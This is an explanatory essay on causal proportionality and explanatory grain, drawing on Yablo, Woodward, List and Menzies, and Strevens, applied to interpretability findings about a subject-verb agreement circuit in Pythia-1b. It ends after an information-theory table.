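# Proportionality and explanatory grain in describing neural network computation

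## The question and the parts of a network

In the philosophy of causation, proportionality is the requirement that a description of a cause include as much detail as the effect depends on, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed it in 1992. Explanatory grain is the amount of detail in a description. Both matter for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research on how the internal workings of trained neural networks cause their behavior, because the same event in a network can be described accurately at very different grains.

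Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", the language model Pythia-1b gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, even though the nearest noun is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how this happens inside the model. Their results support four statements about why "are" comes out ahead:

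- Eighteen particular neurons, ten at the word "keys" and eight at the word "cabinet", had the activations that they had.
- Attention head 7 in layer 13 delivered a particular vector to the word "cabinet".
- Along one learned direction, a feature for grammatical number, that vector had a value typical of plural subjects.
- The subject of the sentence is plural. Number is here a variable in an algorithm: find the number of the subject, carry it to the place where the verb goes, pick the matching form.

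As far as the experiments show, all four statements are true, and each names a cause. What could make one of them a better explanation than the others? To understand the statements, one needs to know how the model gets from text to prediction.

### From text to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Pythia-1b, like nearly all current language models, does this with the transformer architecture. Its parameters are numbers that training adjusts over a huge number of next-token predictions and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text to make a prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that researchers can read every parameter and activation and still have little idea how the model will respond to a new prompt.

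The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in the case of Pythia-1b. Then come the layers, of which this model has 16, and each layer adds something to the vector. The running total goes by the name of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its value after layer $i$ as

$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$

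where $a^{(i)}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ the contribution of its neurons. Every token in the text has its own stream.

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. Pythia-1b has 128 heads, 8 in each layer, and each head's output starts as a vector of 256 numbers.

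A neuron works at one position only. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to it. There are 8,192 neurons in each layer, about 131,000 altogether. (The literature refers to a layer's block of neurons as its MLP, for multilayer perceptron.)

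After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

The network predicts the verb from the stream at "cabinet", but the information that the subject is plural enters three tokens earlier, at "keys", and only attention heads can move it between tokens. According to Yao and colleagues, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 amplify the number signal at "keys". These neurons are plural detectors. Their activations are high for plural nouns, and about the same for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns. Head 7 of layer 13 then moves the signal to "cabinet", where eight neurons in the last two layers raise or lower the logits of the verb forms. Surprisingly, some of these eight seem to work against agreement.

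### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found such a direction for agreement in another model, Google's Gemma 2B. One attention head writes the subject's number along a single direction. A later neuron has positive activations for plural subjects, which promotes plural verbs, and negative activations for singular ones. Adding the direction taken from English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences flipped the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Directions are also useful because a network may represent more features than it has neurons (superposition).

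Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features without deciding in advance which ones. An SAE is a separate model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is only a candidate feature, since nothing in the training guarantees that it matches a property a person would recognise. The results look sensible for agreement. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues found latents that detect the subject's number in early layers and latents that promote a verb's number in later ones. Yao and colleagues knew they wanted grammatical number, so they found the direction that controls it in Pythia-1b with a supervised search instead of an SAE.

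A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. The parts can be heads, neurons or latents, and the circuit's size depends heavily on which kind is used. Jafari and colleagues, in *RelP* (2025), report that about 100 latents account for most of the agreement performance of the very small model Pythia-70M, while accounting for half takes roughly 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues found about 100 neurons sufficient in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, using a different choice of neuron activations. Because these counts vary with the model and the method, they are not enough on their own to determine which kind of part suits the behaviour.

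### Causes as things one could change

Each of the four statements about "are" is a causal claim, and interpretability researchers mostly understand such claims through an account that James Woodward set out in 2003. Its core idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if C is a cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way changes E. The minimal test is that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y or the probabilities of Y's values. An intervention is a change made directly to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, states that for X to be a *direct* cause, Y must change while all the other variables stay fixed.

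X and Y are variables, meaning anything that can take different values. The subject's number is either singular or plural, a neuron's activation varies over a continuous range, and each value of a head's output is a vector. The explanandum, or thing to be explained, is that a variable took the value it did. Here, it is that "are" got a higher probability than "is". On Woodward's account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. "The subject is plural" explains the verb because it comes with the information that a singular subject would have led to "is".

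Correlation is not enough to pass this test. A classifier trained to read grammatical number from a set of activations may be very accurate even if the rest of the network does not use those activations. In that case, changing them would not change the verb.

Networks suit the interventionist account unusually well because researchers can set any activation to any value and run the computation again. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. The obvious method is to set the part's activation to zero, but that value may never occur in normal use, so many researchers instead substitute the part's average activation over a set of texts (mean ablation).

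Activation patching is more targeted. In the agreement case it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" and record how strongly it favours "are".
3. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" again, but replace the activation of one chosen part with the stored one, and let everything after that part recompute.

Any difference in the verb between the last two runs is an effect of that part. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write the difference as $m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$. Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the part, $z_1$ is its ordinary value, $z_2$ is the value the researcher puts in, and $m$ is some measure of the output. The "do" marks an intervention.

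Yao and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's for $m$. It averaged +3.48 over 192 pairs of sentences with the same structure. Replacing the subject with its singular or plural counterpart changed the average to −3.48, a shift of 6.96. Patching only the eighteen neurons and the head changed it to −2.29, a shift of 5.77, or 83% of the shift from replacing the subject. Mean ablation of the same parts reduced the average from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%. The same two measurements for other parts of the model were as follows.

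| Part of Pythia-1b | Patching: share of the full shift | Mean ablation: share of the preference lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All neurons in the relevant layers and positions, plus the head | 88% | 83% |
| 18 neurons plus the head | 83% | 78% |
| The head alone | 68% | 67% |
| One direction in the head's output | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions of that output | −3% | −4.5% |

The single direction does slightly better than the head that contains it, because the remaining 255 dimensions weakly counteract it. None of the rows reaches 100%. A second head in layer 15 and neurons at the word "to" also carry some of the number signal, and the researchers say that their circuit is not the complete mechanism.

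Ablating (switching off) one part of a language model sometimes causes other parts to take over its function. Quanta Magazine describes this as self-repair, and Mueller and colleagues note it for attention heads in particular. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the part did nothing when the model ran normally.

### Too many causes

The minimal test requires only that some intervention has some effect. The neurons, the head, the direction and the subject's number all pass. The 255 leftover dimensions also pass if the thing being explained is the exact size of the preference for "are", since changing them changes it slightly.

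It also allows irrelevant parts and unnecessary precision. If we add a thousand neurons that have nothing to do with grammar to the head and patch the whole collection, the verb will still change, so the collection counts as a cause. Likewise, a statement that gives each of the eighteen activations to six decimal places describes a cause just as much as one that calls them high.

Ranking the candidates by how much of the effect they account for favors larger sets of neurons. The top row of the table ranks first, but it contains about 115,000 neurons, and patching every activation in the network would account for 100% of the effect. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that writing out a whole language model as one giant mathematical function would describe it completely but would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical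 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. They argue that people already know essentially everything there is to know formally about the implementation of neural networks, but lack understanding at the other two levels.

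Mueller and colleagues ask what the right unit of analysis is and find a drawback in every candidate. Whole layers are few and easy to test but hard to interpret. Researchers can examine neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads are far fewer than neurons, but each one outputs a vector that may serve several purposes. Directions tend to be easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many, and finding the good ones requires extra methods that may introduce errors.

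Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has one idealised explanation in terms of the structures that the network learned. They judge a proposed explanation by how closely its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of decomposition as an open problem and doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and interpretability researchers may likewise need different decompositions to control a model, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

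The comparison with biology is persuasive about purposes, but it does not remove the problem. Even if everyone agrees on the purpose and on what needs explaining, namely why "are" scored higher than "is" in this sentence, all four statements remain candidate explanations, as do their padded and over-precise variants. Some of these look clearly worse than others.

The four statements differ partly in how specific they are. Philosophers call a general property a determinable, and a more specific way of having it a determinate. The terms are relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example of red, which is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. In Pythia-1b, having a value typical of plural subjects along the number direction is a determinable, and having a particular value in that range is one of its determinates. (The terms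 do not fit every contrast among the four statements. For example, the eighteen neurons are separate parts from head 7, at other stages of the same route, rather than a more specific way of being head 7.) If every value in the plural range would have led to "are", then the exact value looks like detail that the explanation could do without, and proportionality is meant to make this kind of judgement precise.

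## Yablo's requirement that a cause match its effect

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. In his 1992 paper "Mental Causation", Yablo says she pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) reports this verdict in a weaker form, that the claim about red is at least preferable to the claim about scarlet, and a stronger form, that in this case the claim about red is true and the claim about scarlet is false. "Scarlet" is too specific. Someone told only that the scarlet colour caused the peck doesn't learn that Sophie would have pecked at other reds too.

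A cause can also be too general. In an example that goes back to Donald Davidson, a bolt snaps and a bridge collapses. Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* adds a safety mechanism that would have spread the load harmlessly if the bolt had snapped gradually. The collapse then depended on the snap being sudden, so "the bolt's snapping suddenly" describes the cause better than "the bolt's snapping". Without the mechanism, any snap would have brought the bridge down, and "suddenly" is an unnecessary detail. Which description is better therefore depends on whether the bridge has the mechanism.

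Yablo developed the idea to defend the view that mental states cause behaviour. A headache makes someone wince, but a brain state is enough to guarantee the wince, so the headache seems to play no causal role. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo replies that the pain is related to the brain state roughly as red is to scarlet. When a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson pecks at a crimson patch, nobody concludes that the patch's redness made no difference just because its being crimson was sufficient. If the person would still have winced with the same pain but a different underlying brain state, the pain is a better candidate for the cause than the brain state.

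### Screening off, enough and required

In "Wide Causation", a paper of 1997, Yablo gave definitions that rest on a single relation, screening off. Here $c$ and $c^*$ are two candidate causes of an effect $e$:

$c$ screens off $c^*$ from $e$ if and only if $(c \wedge \neg c^*) > e$

The symbol $>$ stands for a counterfactual: if the left side had been true, the right side would have been true. The formula therefore means that $e$ would still have occurred if $c$ had occurred without $c^*$. Suppose Suzy screams while throwing a rock at a window. Had she thrown it in silence, the window would still have shattered, so the throw screens off the scream. The other definitions compare a cause with its own determinates and determinables:

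- $c$ is enough for $e$ if and only if $c$ screens off all its determinates from $e$.
- $c$ is required for $e$ if and only if none of $c$'s determinables screens it off from $e$.
- $c$ is proportional to $e$ if and only if it is both enough and required.

In the pigeon example, red is enough for the peck. Had the target been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. The same goes for any more exact shade that the target had. It screens off shades of red that the target didn't have, such as crimson, because the actual target was red without being crimson and she pecked. Red is also required. Had the target been coloured but not red, Sophie would have ignored it, so being coloured, a determinable of red, does not screen off red. Neither does anything more general, so red is proportional to the peck.

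The target's being scarlet is enough for the pigeon to peck, since a slightly different shade of scarlet would have worked just as well. It isn't required, because being red screens it off. Being coloured isn't enough, since the pigeon doesn't peck at a target of the wrong colour.

If the bolt on the bridge with the safety mechanism had snapped, but not suddenly, the bridge would have stood. The bolt's snapping is therefore not enough for the collapse, because it fails to screen off the sudden snapping. The sudden snapping is required, and it is also enough unless the collapse depended on something more specific, such as the snap taking less than a hundredth of a second. Without the mechanism, the bridge would have collapsed even if the snapping had not been sudden, so the snapping screens off the sudden snapping, which is no longer required.

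The same test applies to the number direction in Pythia-1b. The plural range screens off the exact value if "are" would still have been more likely than "is" with a different plural value along that direction. A researcher can check this by patching in other plural values, whereas Yablo had to stipulate what Sophie had learned.

### Two rival definitions

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) define proportionality without comparing a cause to its determinates at all. They require two counterfactuals:

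$c > e \quad \text{and} \quad \neg c > \neg e$

A cause that matches its effect is both sufficient and necessary for it. On a common theory of counterfactuals, $c > e$ is automatically true whenever $c$ and $e$ both actually happened, which would make every actual event sufficient for every other. List and Menzies therefore require $e$ to occur in all the relevant situations in which $c$ occurs, where these include the actual situation and extend somewhat beyond it. Across the relevant situations, the effect must then occur when the cause does and not otherwise. The target's being red meets this requirement, because Sophie pecks at the red targets and not at the others. Its being scarlet is not necessary, because she also pecks when the target is crimson. With the safety mechanism in place, the bolt's snapping is not sufficient, because some of the relevant snaps are gradual.

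Michael Strevens (2004, 2008) starts from causal sufficiency instead. He talks about difference-making and not about proportionality, but Rubenstein puts the idea in the same terms:

$c$ is proportional to $e$ if and only if $c$ causally suffices for $e$ and none of its determinables does.

One can think of this as deleting detail from a cause for as long as the remainder still guarantees the effect. From scarlet one can go up to red, but not on to coloured. From the sudden snapping one can go up to snapping only if there is no safety mechanism. (Woodward's version is about how well an equation between two variables captures the dependence of one on the other.)

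All three definitions give the same answers for the pigeon and the bridge. They give different answers for a plant that dies because nobody watered it, a case Rubenstein discusses in the companion article, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*. Most people would agree that the plant's death was caused by the failure of the gardener, who was supposed to water it. They would not blame the Queen of England, although the plant would have lived if she had watered it.

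On Yablo's definition, neither omission is proportional. If the gardener had not watered the plant but someone else had, the plant would have survived. The gardener's omission therefore fails to screen off the more specific fact that no one watered the plant, so it is not enough for the plant's death. The same argument applies to the Queen's omission. List and Menzies's account can distinguish the two. If the relevant situations include some where the gardener waters the plant but none where a stranger does, the plant dies exactly when the gardener fails to water it. The Queen does not water it in any of these situations, and in some of them it lives. Strevens's definition gives the same result if we hold fixed that nobody but the gardener waters the plant.

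This apparent objection to Yablo depends largely on the choice of background assumptions. The rivals assume that strangers don't water the plant. A defender of screening off could assume this too, and then "no one watered it" and "the gardener didn't water it" would amount to the same thing and the objection would disappear. Sara Bernstein has also questioned whether no one's watering the plant is a determinate of the gardener's not watering it.

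Two other cases count against List and Menzies. In one, the proposed cause of Sophie's pecking is the presentation of a red target together with the existence of black holes. Black holes exist in every relevant situation, so this conjunction varies with the pecking exactly as the red target does and is equally proportional on the covariation definition. Strevens can drop the black holes because the target alone is sufficient. Yablo can drop them because Sophie would have pecked without them, provided that the conjunction counts as a determinate of the target's presentation.

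The coin case is a problem for Yablo as well. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape, not its monetary value. But coins of different values have different sizes and shapes, so if this one had been worth a different amount, it would probably have sounded different. Its value therefore covaries with the sound. Screening off doesn't help, because size and shape are not a more specific way of having a value (a coin could keep both and be worth less). Strevens's approach does better, provided one can explain the sense in which the size and shape are sufficient for the sound and the value isn't.

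An interventionist can answer more quickly by changing only the coin's value. If a government declared the coin worthless, it would sound the same. Changing one thing at a time matters for networks because many activations are correlated. If "had this activation been different" is allowed to mean "had the text been different, so that this activation and many others changed", almost any correlated activation can look like a proportional cause. Patching one activation while leaving its correlates alone rules out that reading.

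Strevens's definition also has problems. It struggles with a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut, for instance, because half of the sledgehammer would have been sufficient. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, replaces the covariation account with a version of proportionality in the spirit of Yablo's 1992 paper. He argues that this solves two problems for List and Menzies while still allowing the properties that the special sciences study to be causes.

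### In what sense is the proportional cause better?

The definitions specify when a cause is proportional. They do not settle what is wrong with a cause that isn't.

List and Menzies, and Strevens, tie proportionality to truth. If $c$ causes $e$, then $c$ is proportional to $e$, so "the scarlet colour caused the peck" is simply false. Rubenstein describes this view as much discussed and rarely held. List and Menzies also suggest that proportionality is sufficient for causation, while for Strevens it is what has to be added to a weaker relation of causal influence. The view needs a fine-grained account of what causes are. If the snapping and the sudden snapping were one event under two descriptions, it could hardly cause the collapse under one description and fail to under the other. (Someone who thinks that causal claims contain hidden contrasts, such as "suddenly rather than gradually",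 has another way out.)

On a more relaxed view, the over-specific claim is true but explains less well, or not at all. Davidson held that there is only one snapping, and that if its suddenness mattered, only a description that mentions it explains the collapse. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit discuss a conductor who is annoyed when Fred coughs. Fred's cough may have caused the annoyance, but the explanation may be the more general fact that someone coughed.

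Brad Weslake and Woodward treat explanatory value as a matter of degree. On their view, the bolt's sudden snapping is a cause of the collapse even if the suddenness was irrelevant, because preventing the bolt from snapping at all would have saved the bridge. Citing just the snapping still explains the collapse better. This view fits interpretability research most naturally, since the researchers' minimal test for a cause also accepts over-specific causes.

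Thomas Bontly and Cei Maslen think the fault in a disproportionate causal claim is that it is inappropriate to say. Bontly appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. A speaker who mentions that the bolt snapped suddenly implies that the suddenness mattered. If it didn't, the speaker has misled the listener, even though the sentence may be true.

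Maslen doubts that the more specific claim is more informative. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "the bolt's snapping caused the collapse" implies that any kind of snap would have been enough, which the claim about sudden snapping does not. Her own explanation is that "suddenly" suggests the wrong contrast, namely that the bridge fell because the bolt snapped suddenly rather than gradually.

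Maslen's account works for the pigeon but not for the bridge with the safety mechanism. In the bridge case, the vague claim suggests only that the bridge fell because the bolt snapped rather than stayed whole, and that seems true. Maslen accepts this and denies that we prefer the more detailed claim in such cases. This is a serious drawback, at least for anyone who wants to explain mechanisms, because an explanation of the collapse that leaves out the suddenness of the snap also leaves out the reason the safety mechanism didn't work.

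Rubenstein says it is a mistake to credit Yablo, as philosophers often do, with the view that a cause must be proportional to its effect. In the 1992 paper, Yablo denied that proportionality is necessary and wrote that, of two candidate causes, "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". He also recognised there that redundant causes (where a backup would have produced the effect anyway) are a problem for a strict requirement. By 2003 he was willing to trade proportionality off against naturalness (how far a property marks a real division in the world). This helps to exclude disjunctive causes such as "a red target or a tickle under the chin".

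The error is understandable, because in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* Yablo states the principle in the form "c causes e only if", which expresses a necessary condition. But he introduces it by saying that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible", and then argues that the headache is *more* proportional to the wince than the brain state is. The texts fit together best if proportionality is a way of choosing between candidate causes. On this reading, red is the cause rather than scarlet because red is more proportional to the effect, and a candidate with some surplus detail can still be the cause if no rival is more proportional.

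### Which situations, and which determinates

All of these definitions depend on judgements about which situations are relevant, and the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals doesn't supply those judgements. Suppose that, in the example of the bridge without the safety mechanism, the bolt wouldn't have snapped at all if it hadn't snapped suddenly. By the usual standards, the bridge would then have stood if the bolt hadn't snapped suddenly, so the sudden snapping passes List and Menzies's test for necessity, although the suddenness was irrelevant. To get the right answer, one has to include gradual snapping among the relevant situations even though it was never going to happen.

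Judging whether red is enough to make Sophie peck requires excluding some situations, since she would not peck at a red target if she were blindfolded. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes another case, from Bram Vaassen, in which a physically possible way of presenting a red target ejects a stray particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon. If such cases count, red is no longer enough, and the proportional cause becomes the *normal* presentation of a red target. Researchers also have to choose which situations count when they set an activation to a value that no text would produce. If "is" scores higher than "are" at such a value, the definition of "enough" does not settle whether that counts against the claim that a plural value was enough.

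Yablo and Strevens also need to know which causes are determinates of which. Suppose $c^*$ determines $c$ whenever the occurrence of $c^*$ necessitates that of $c$. Then a rock's being thrown determines its either being thrown or hitting the window. Had the rock hit the window without anyone throwing it, the window would still have shattered. This definition therefore implies, absurdly, that the throw is not required for the shattering.

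Under a stricter rule, one event is a determinate of another only if both involve the same object at the same time and differ in how specific the property is. This removes the problem with the rock, but it also means that Fred's coughing is no longer a determinate of someone's coughing, because "someone" is more general about the object, not the property. *Crimson brain, red mind* disputes even Yablo's original application, arguing that mental and physical properties fail several conditions on true determination. One such condition is that determinates of the same determinable exclude one another, as scarlet and crimson do.

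Why not drop the restriction and compare every candidate cause with every other? Yablo calls the resulting demand superproportionality: a cause must screen off all its rivals, and none of them may screen it off. He argues that hardly anything would survive it. A cause works through later intermediate events, and once those are fixed, it makes no further difference whether the cause occurred. As a rough calculation, suppose that any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. Its chance of surviving a single rival is then 1/4, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of $n$ candidates survives is

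$\left(1 - (1/4)^{n-1}\right)^n$

This comes to 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. (Two candidates cannot both survive each other, so the independence assumption isn't quite right. Correcting for that gives 50% for two and still 98% for five.)

Yablo's test therefore needs the restriction to determinates. With it, the test can compare an exact value along Pythia-1b's number direction with the plural range that contains it, but it cannot rank separate parts of the network, such as the neurons at "keys" and head 7, against each other.

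## Woodward's version for variables and how to measure it

Yablo's definitions apply to events and properties, which are either present or absent. Woodward applies proportionality to variables. A statement such as "the target was scarlet" doesn't specify the alternative. This matters because changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie the pigeon from pecking, but changing it to crimson doesn't. Naming a variable and its values, such as "red" and "not red", specifies which changes the claim is about.

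In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward holds that only variables can be causes, not things. Strictly speaking, the voltage across a cell membrane can be a cause but the membrane itself can't. By the same reasoning, "head 7 caused 'are'" is shorthand for a claim about the vector that head 7 outputs. A claim about variables describes how a range of outcomes depends on a range of conditions. Such a claim can be more or less complete, so Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree.

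### Condition (P) and the platform

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, quote the condition that Woodward proposed in 2010 and label it (P). It describes an ideal that the dependence of the effect on the cause should at least approximate:

- (a) The dependence conveys, explicitly or implicitly, accurate information about the conditions under which the alternative states of the effect will occur.
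- (b) It conveys only such information, so the description of the cause does not distinguish states that make no difference to the effect.

In *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, Rubenstein separates Woodward's version of proportionality into three parts, using Woodward's example of a platform that collapses under any weight above 1000 kg. The effect variable has two values, collapse and no collapse, and an equation links it to a variable for the weight. The equation is exhaustive to the degree that it covers the relevant situations, and accurate to the degree that it is true in the situations it covers. It is parsimonious to the degree that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. Four ways of defining the weight variable show how an equation can do well on one part and poorly on another.

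| Values of the weight variable | Exhaustive | Accurate | Parsimonious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1000 kg; not above 1000 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1600 kg; 800 kg | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1600 kg; any other weight | Yes | No | Yes |
| The exact weight in kg | Yes | Yes | No |

The variable with only the values 1600 kg and 800 kg gives the right result for both weights but has no value for 1200 kg. Replacing "800 kg" with "any other weight" covers 1200 kg, but the equation then falsely implies that the platform would survive that weight. Using the exact weight as the variable makes the equation exhaustive and accurate but not parsimonious, because it distinguishes 1600 kg from 1601 kg although both have the same result. Exhaustivity and accuracy together correspond to clause (a) of Woodward's condition, and parsimony corresponds to clause (b).

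As with Yablo's definitions, somebody has to decide which situations are relevant. For example, a 1 kg bomb would also bring down the platform, but nobody would call the 1000 kg threshold less accurate because of that.

The natural way to turn an ordinary sentence of the form "c caused e" into variables is to give the cause and the effect two values each, "it happened" and "it didn't". The resulting model is automatically exhaustive and parsimonious, so of the three parts only accuracy can vary. Rubenstein points out that this amounts to a graded version of List and Menzies's test, which requires the effect to occur when the cause does and not otherwise.

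### Dropping parsimony

Woodward later gave up clause (b) in response to objections from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober and from Franklin-Hall. Under his 2018 version, (P*), when several causal claims about the same effect all pass a minimal interventionist test, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence" that hold for that effect. The version in his 2021 book, *Causation with a Human Face*, is similar. In an excerpt quoted in Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, one choice of variable satisfies proportionality better than another to the extent that the claims made with it avoid falsity and omission.

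Under the revised condition, the variable with values "1600 kg" and "800 kg" is still less proportional than "above 1000 kg", because it omits most weights. The variable with values "1600 kg" and "any other weight" is also less proportional, because it leads to falsehoods. But the exact weight is now as proportional as "above 1000 kg", since neither omits or misstates anything about when the platform collapses. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* illustrates the same result with a light bulb. A dial with ten positions, five that turn the bulb on and five that turn it off, is as proportional to the light as a simple switch.

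So the revised condition permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. This is a considerable loss, because Yablo introduced proportionality to show that a coarse cause can be better than a fine one. Rubenstein says that dropping parsimony appears to undermine any preference for generality. Any sufficient cause, however specific, can be one value of a variable that is detailed enough to be fully exhaustive and accurate.

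Hitchcock thinks the tie is correct. In his example, a picture hook can hold 20 pounds, and a picture weighing 32 pounds falls. He explains the fall in three lines:

$W = 32, \quad F = g(W), \quad F = 1$

Here $W$ is the weight in pounds, $F$ is 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it doesn't, and the function $g$ gives 1 for weights above 20 and 0 otherwise. The first equation describes what happened, and the second describes how falling depends on weight. The extra detail in "32 pounds" isn't misleading, because $g$ shows where the threshold is. Hitchcock suspects that Yablo's condition seemed necessary only because philosophers expected the phrase that names the cause to convey both the event and the dependence. He even has a reason to prefer the exact weight, because it also helps determine the picture's shipping cost and whether he can lift it, whereas "more than 20 pounds" is useful only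 for this hook.

In his reply on the same page, Woodward accepts most of this. He reduces proportionality to the rule that an explanation needs no more detail than it takes to specify fully what the values of the effect depend on, although there may be nothing wrong with giving more.

Under Woodward's revised condition, a list of the eighteen activations behind "are" in Pythia-1b, each given to six decimal places, is still a poor explanation because it omits what the model would have done with other activations. If we add a rule that gives the verb for every combination of activations, the explanation is as good as any coarser one by the same standard.

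### When finer detail stops mattering

Woodward's rule about stopping relies on conditional irrelevance. Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, considers replacing many lower-level variables, all causally relevant to some effect $E$, with far fewer upper-level ones. The replacement is legitimate if, once interventions have fixed the upper-level variables, further interventions on the lower-level variables that are consistent with those values do not change $E$. If $M(x)$ is the value of the coarse variable when the system is in the detailed state $x$, one can write the condition as

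$P(E \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = P(E \mid \mathrm{do}(x')) \quad \text{whenever} \quad M(x) = M(x')$

The standard example is a gas, whose molecules can move in a huge number of ways that all give the same temperature. To a first approximation, the differences between these ways of moving do not affect the pressure. Another example comes from chemistry, where the forces inside atomic nuclei matter because there would be no stable atoms if those forces were different enough. But Woodward argues that a few variables, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, capture everything about those forces that is relevant to chemical behaviour.

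Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that more than one physical state can realise the same higher-level property. Conditional irrelevance requires that the differences among those states make no difference to the effect. Red is multiply realizable because scarlet and crimson are both ways of being red. Once we know that the target is red, its exact shade is irrelevant to whether Sophie pecks. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, the shade matters, even though red is still multiply realizable.

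Woodward also uses this idea to decide whether a coarse variable is a cause at all. If the effect of setting the temperature to a certain value depended on how the molecules realised it, the intervention would be ambiguous, and he would not count temperature as a cause of that effect. (He allows for rare exceptions among the realising states.)

Both proportionality and conditional irrelevance are relative to a stated explanandum. In a simple example from Gebharter and Eronen, a detailed cause has four equally likely states, and a coarse cause groups them into two pairs. A detailed effect also has four states, one for each state of the detailed cause, and a coarse effect groups those into two pairs. The coarse cause is more proportional to the coarse effect, while the detailed cause is more proportional to the detailed effect.

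Yao and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-1b came close to testing conditional irrelevance. Patching the 255 dimensions of head 7's output that lie outside the number direction changed the average preference for the right verb only slightly. So once the value along the number direction is fixed, the other dimensions may well be irrelevant to which verb gets the higher probability, though they still affect how much higher it is. Because these results are averages, the preferred verb may have changed in individual sentences.

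### Measuring the fit in bits

Information theory provides a way to put numbers on all this. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, adapted such measures to causation. In the causal version, the values of the cause come from interventions, which $\hat{X}$ indicates:

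$I(Y; \hat{X}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{X})$

The interventions cut $X$ off from its own causes, so a correlation due to a common cause of $X$ and $Y$ doesn't count.

Suppose Sophie sees eight equally likely shades, four red, two orange and two blue, and pecks only at the red ones. She is then equally likely to peck or not, so whether she pecks has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning the exact shade removes all of that uncertainty, as does learning whether the target is red. Learning whether it is scarlet removes much less. The target is scarlet one time in eight, and then she certainly pecks. Otherwise seven shades remain, three of them red, and the uncertainty is still 0.985 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $7/8 \times 0.985 = 0.862$ bits, so learning whether the target is scarlet provides only 0.138 bits of information.

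The table divides the mutual information by three different entropies. "Warm" covers the red and orange shades, so it is too general.

| Cause variable | Divided by entropy of the effect | Divided by entropy of the cause | Divided by joint entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact shade | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Red or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Warm or not | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

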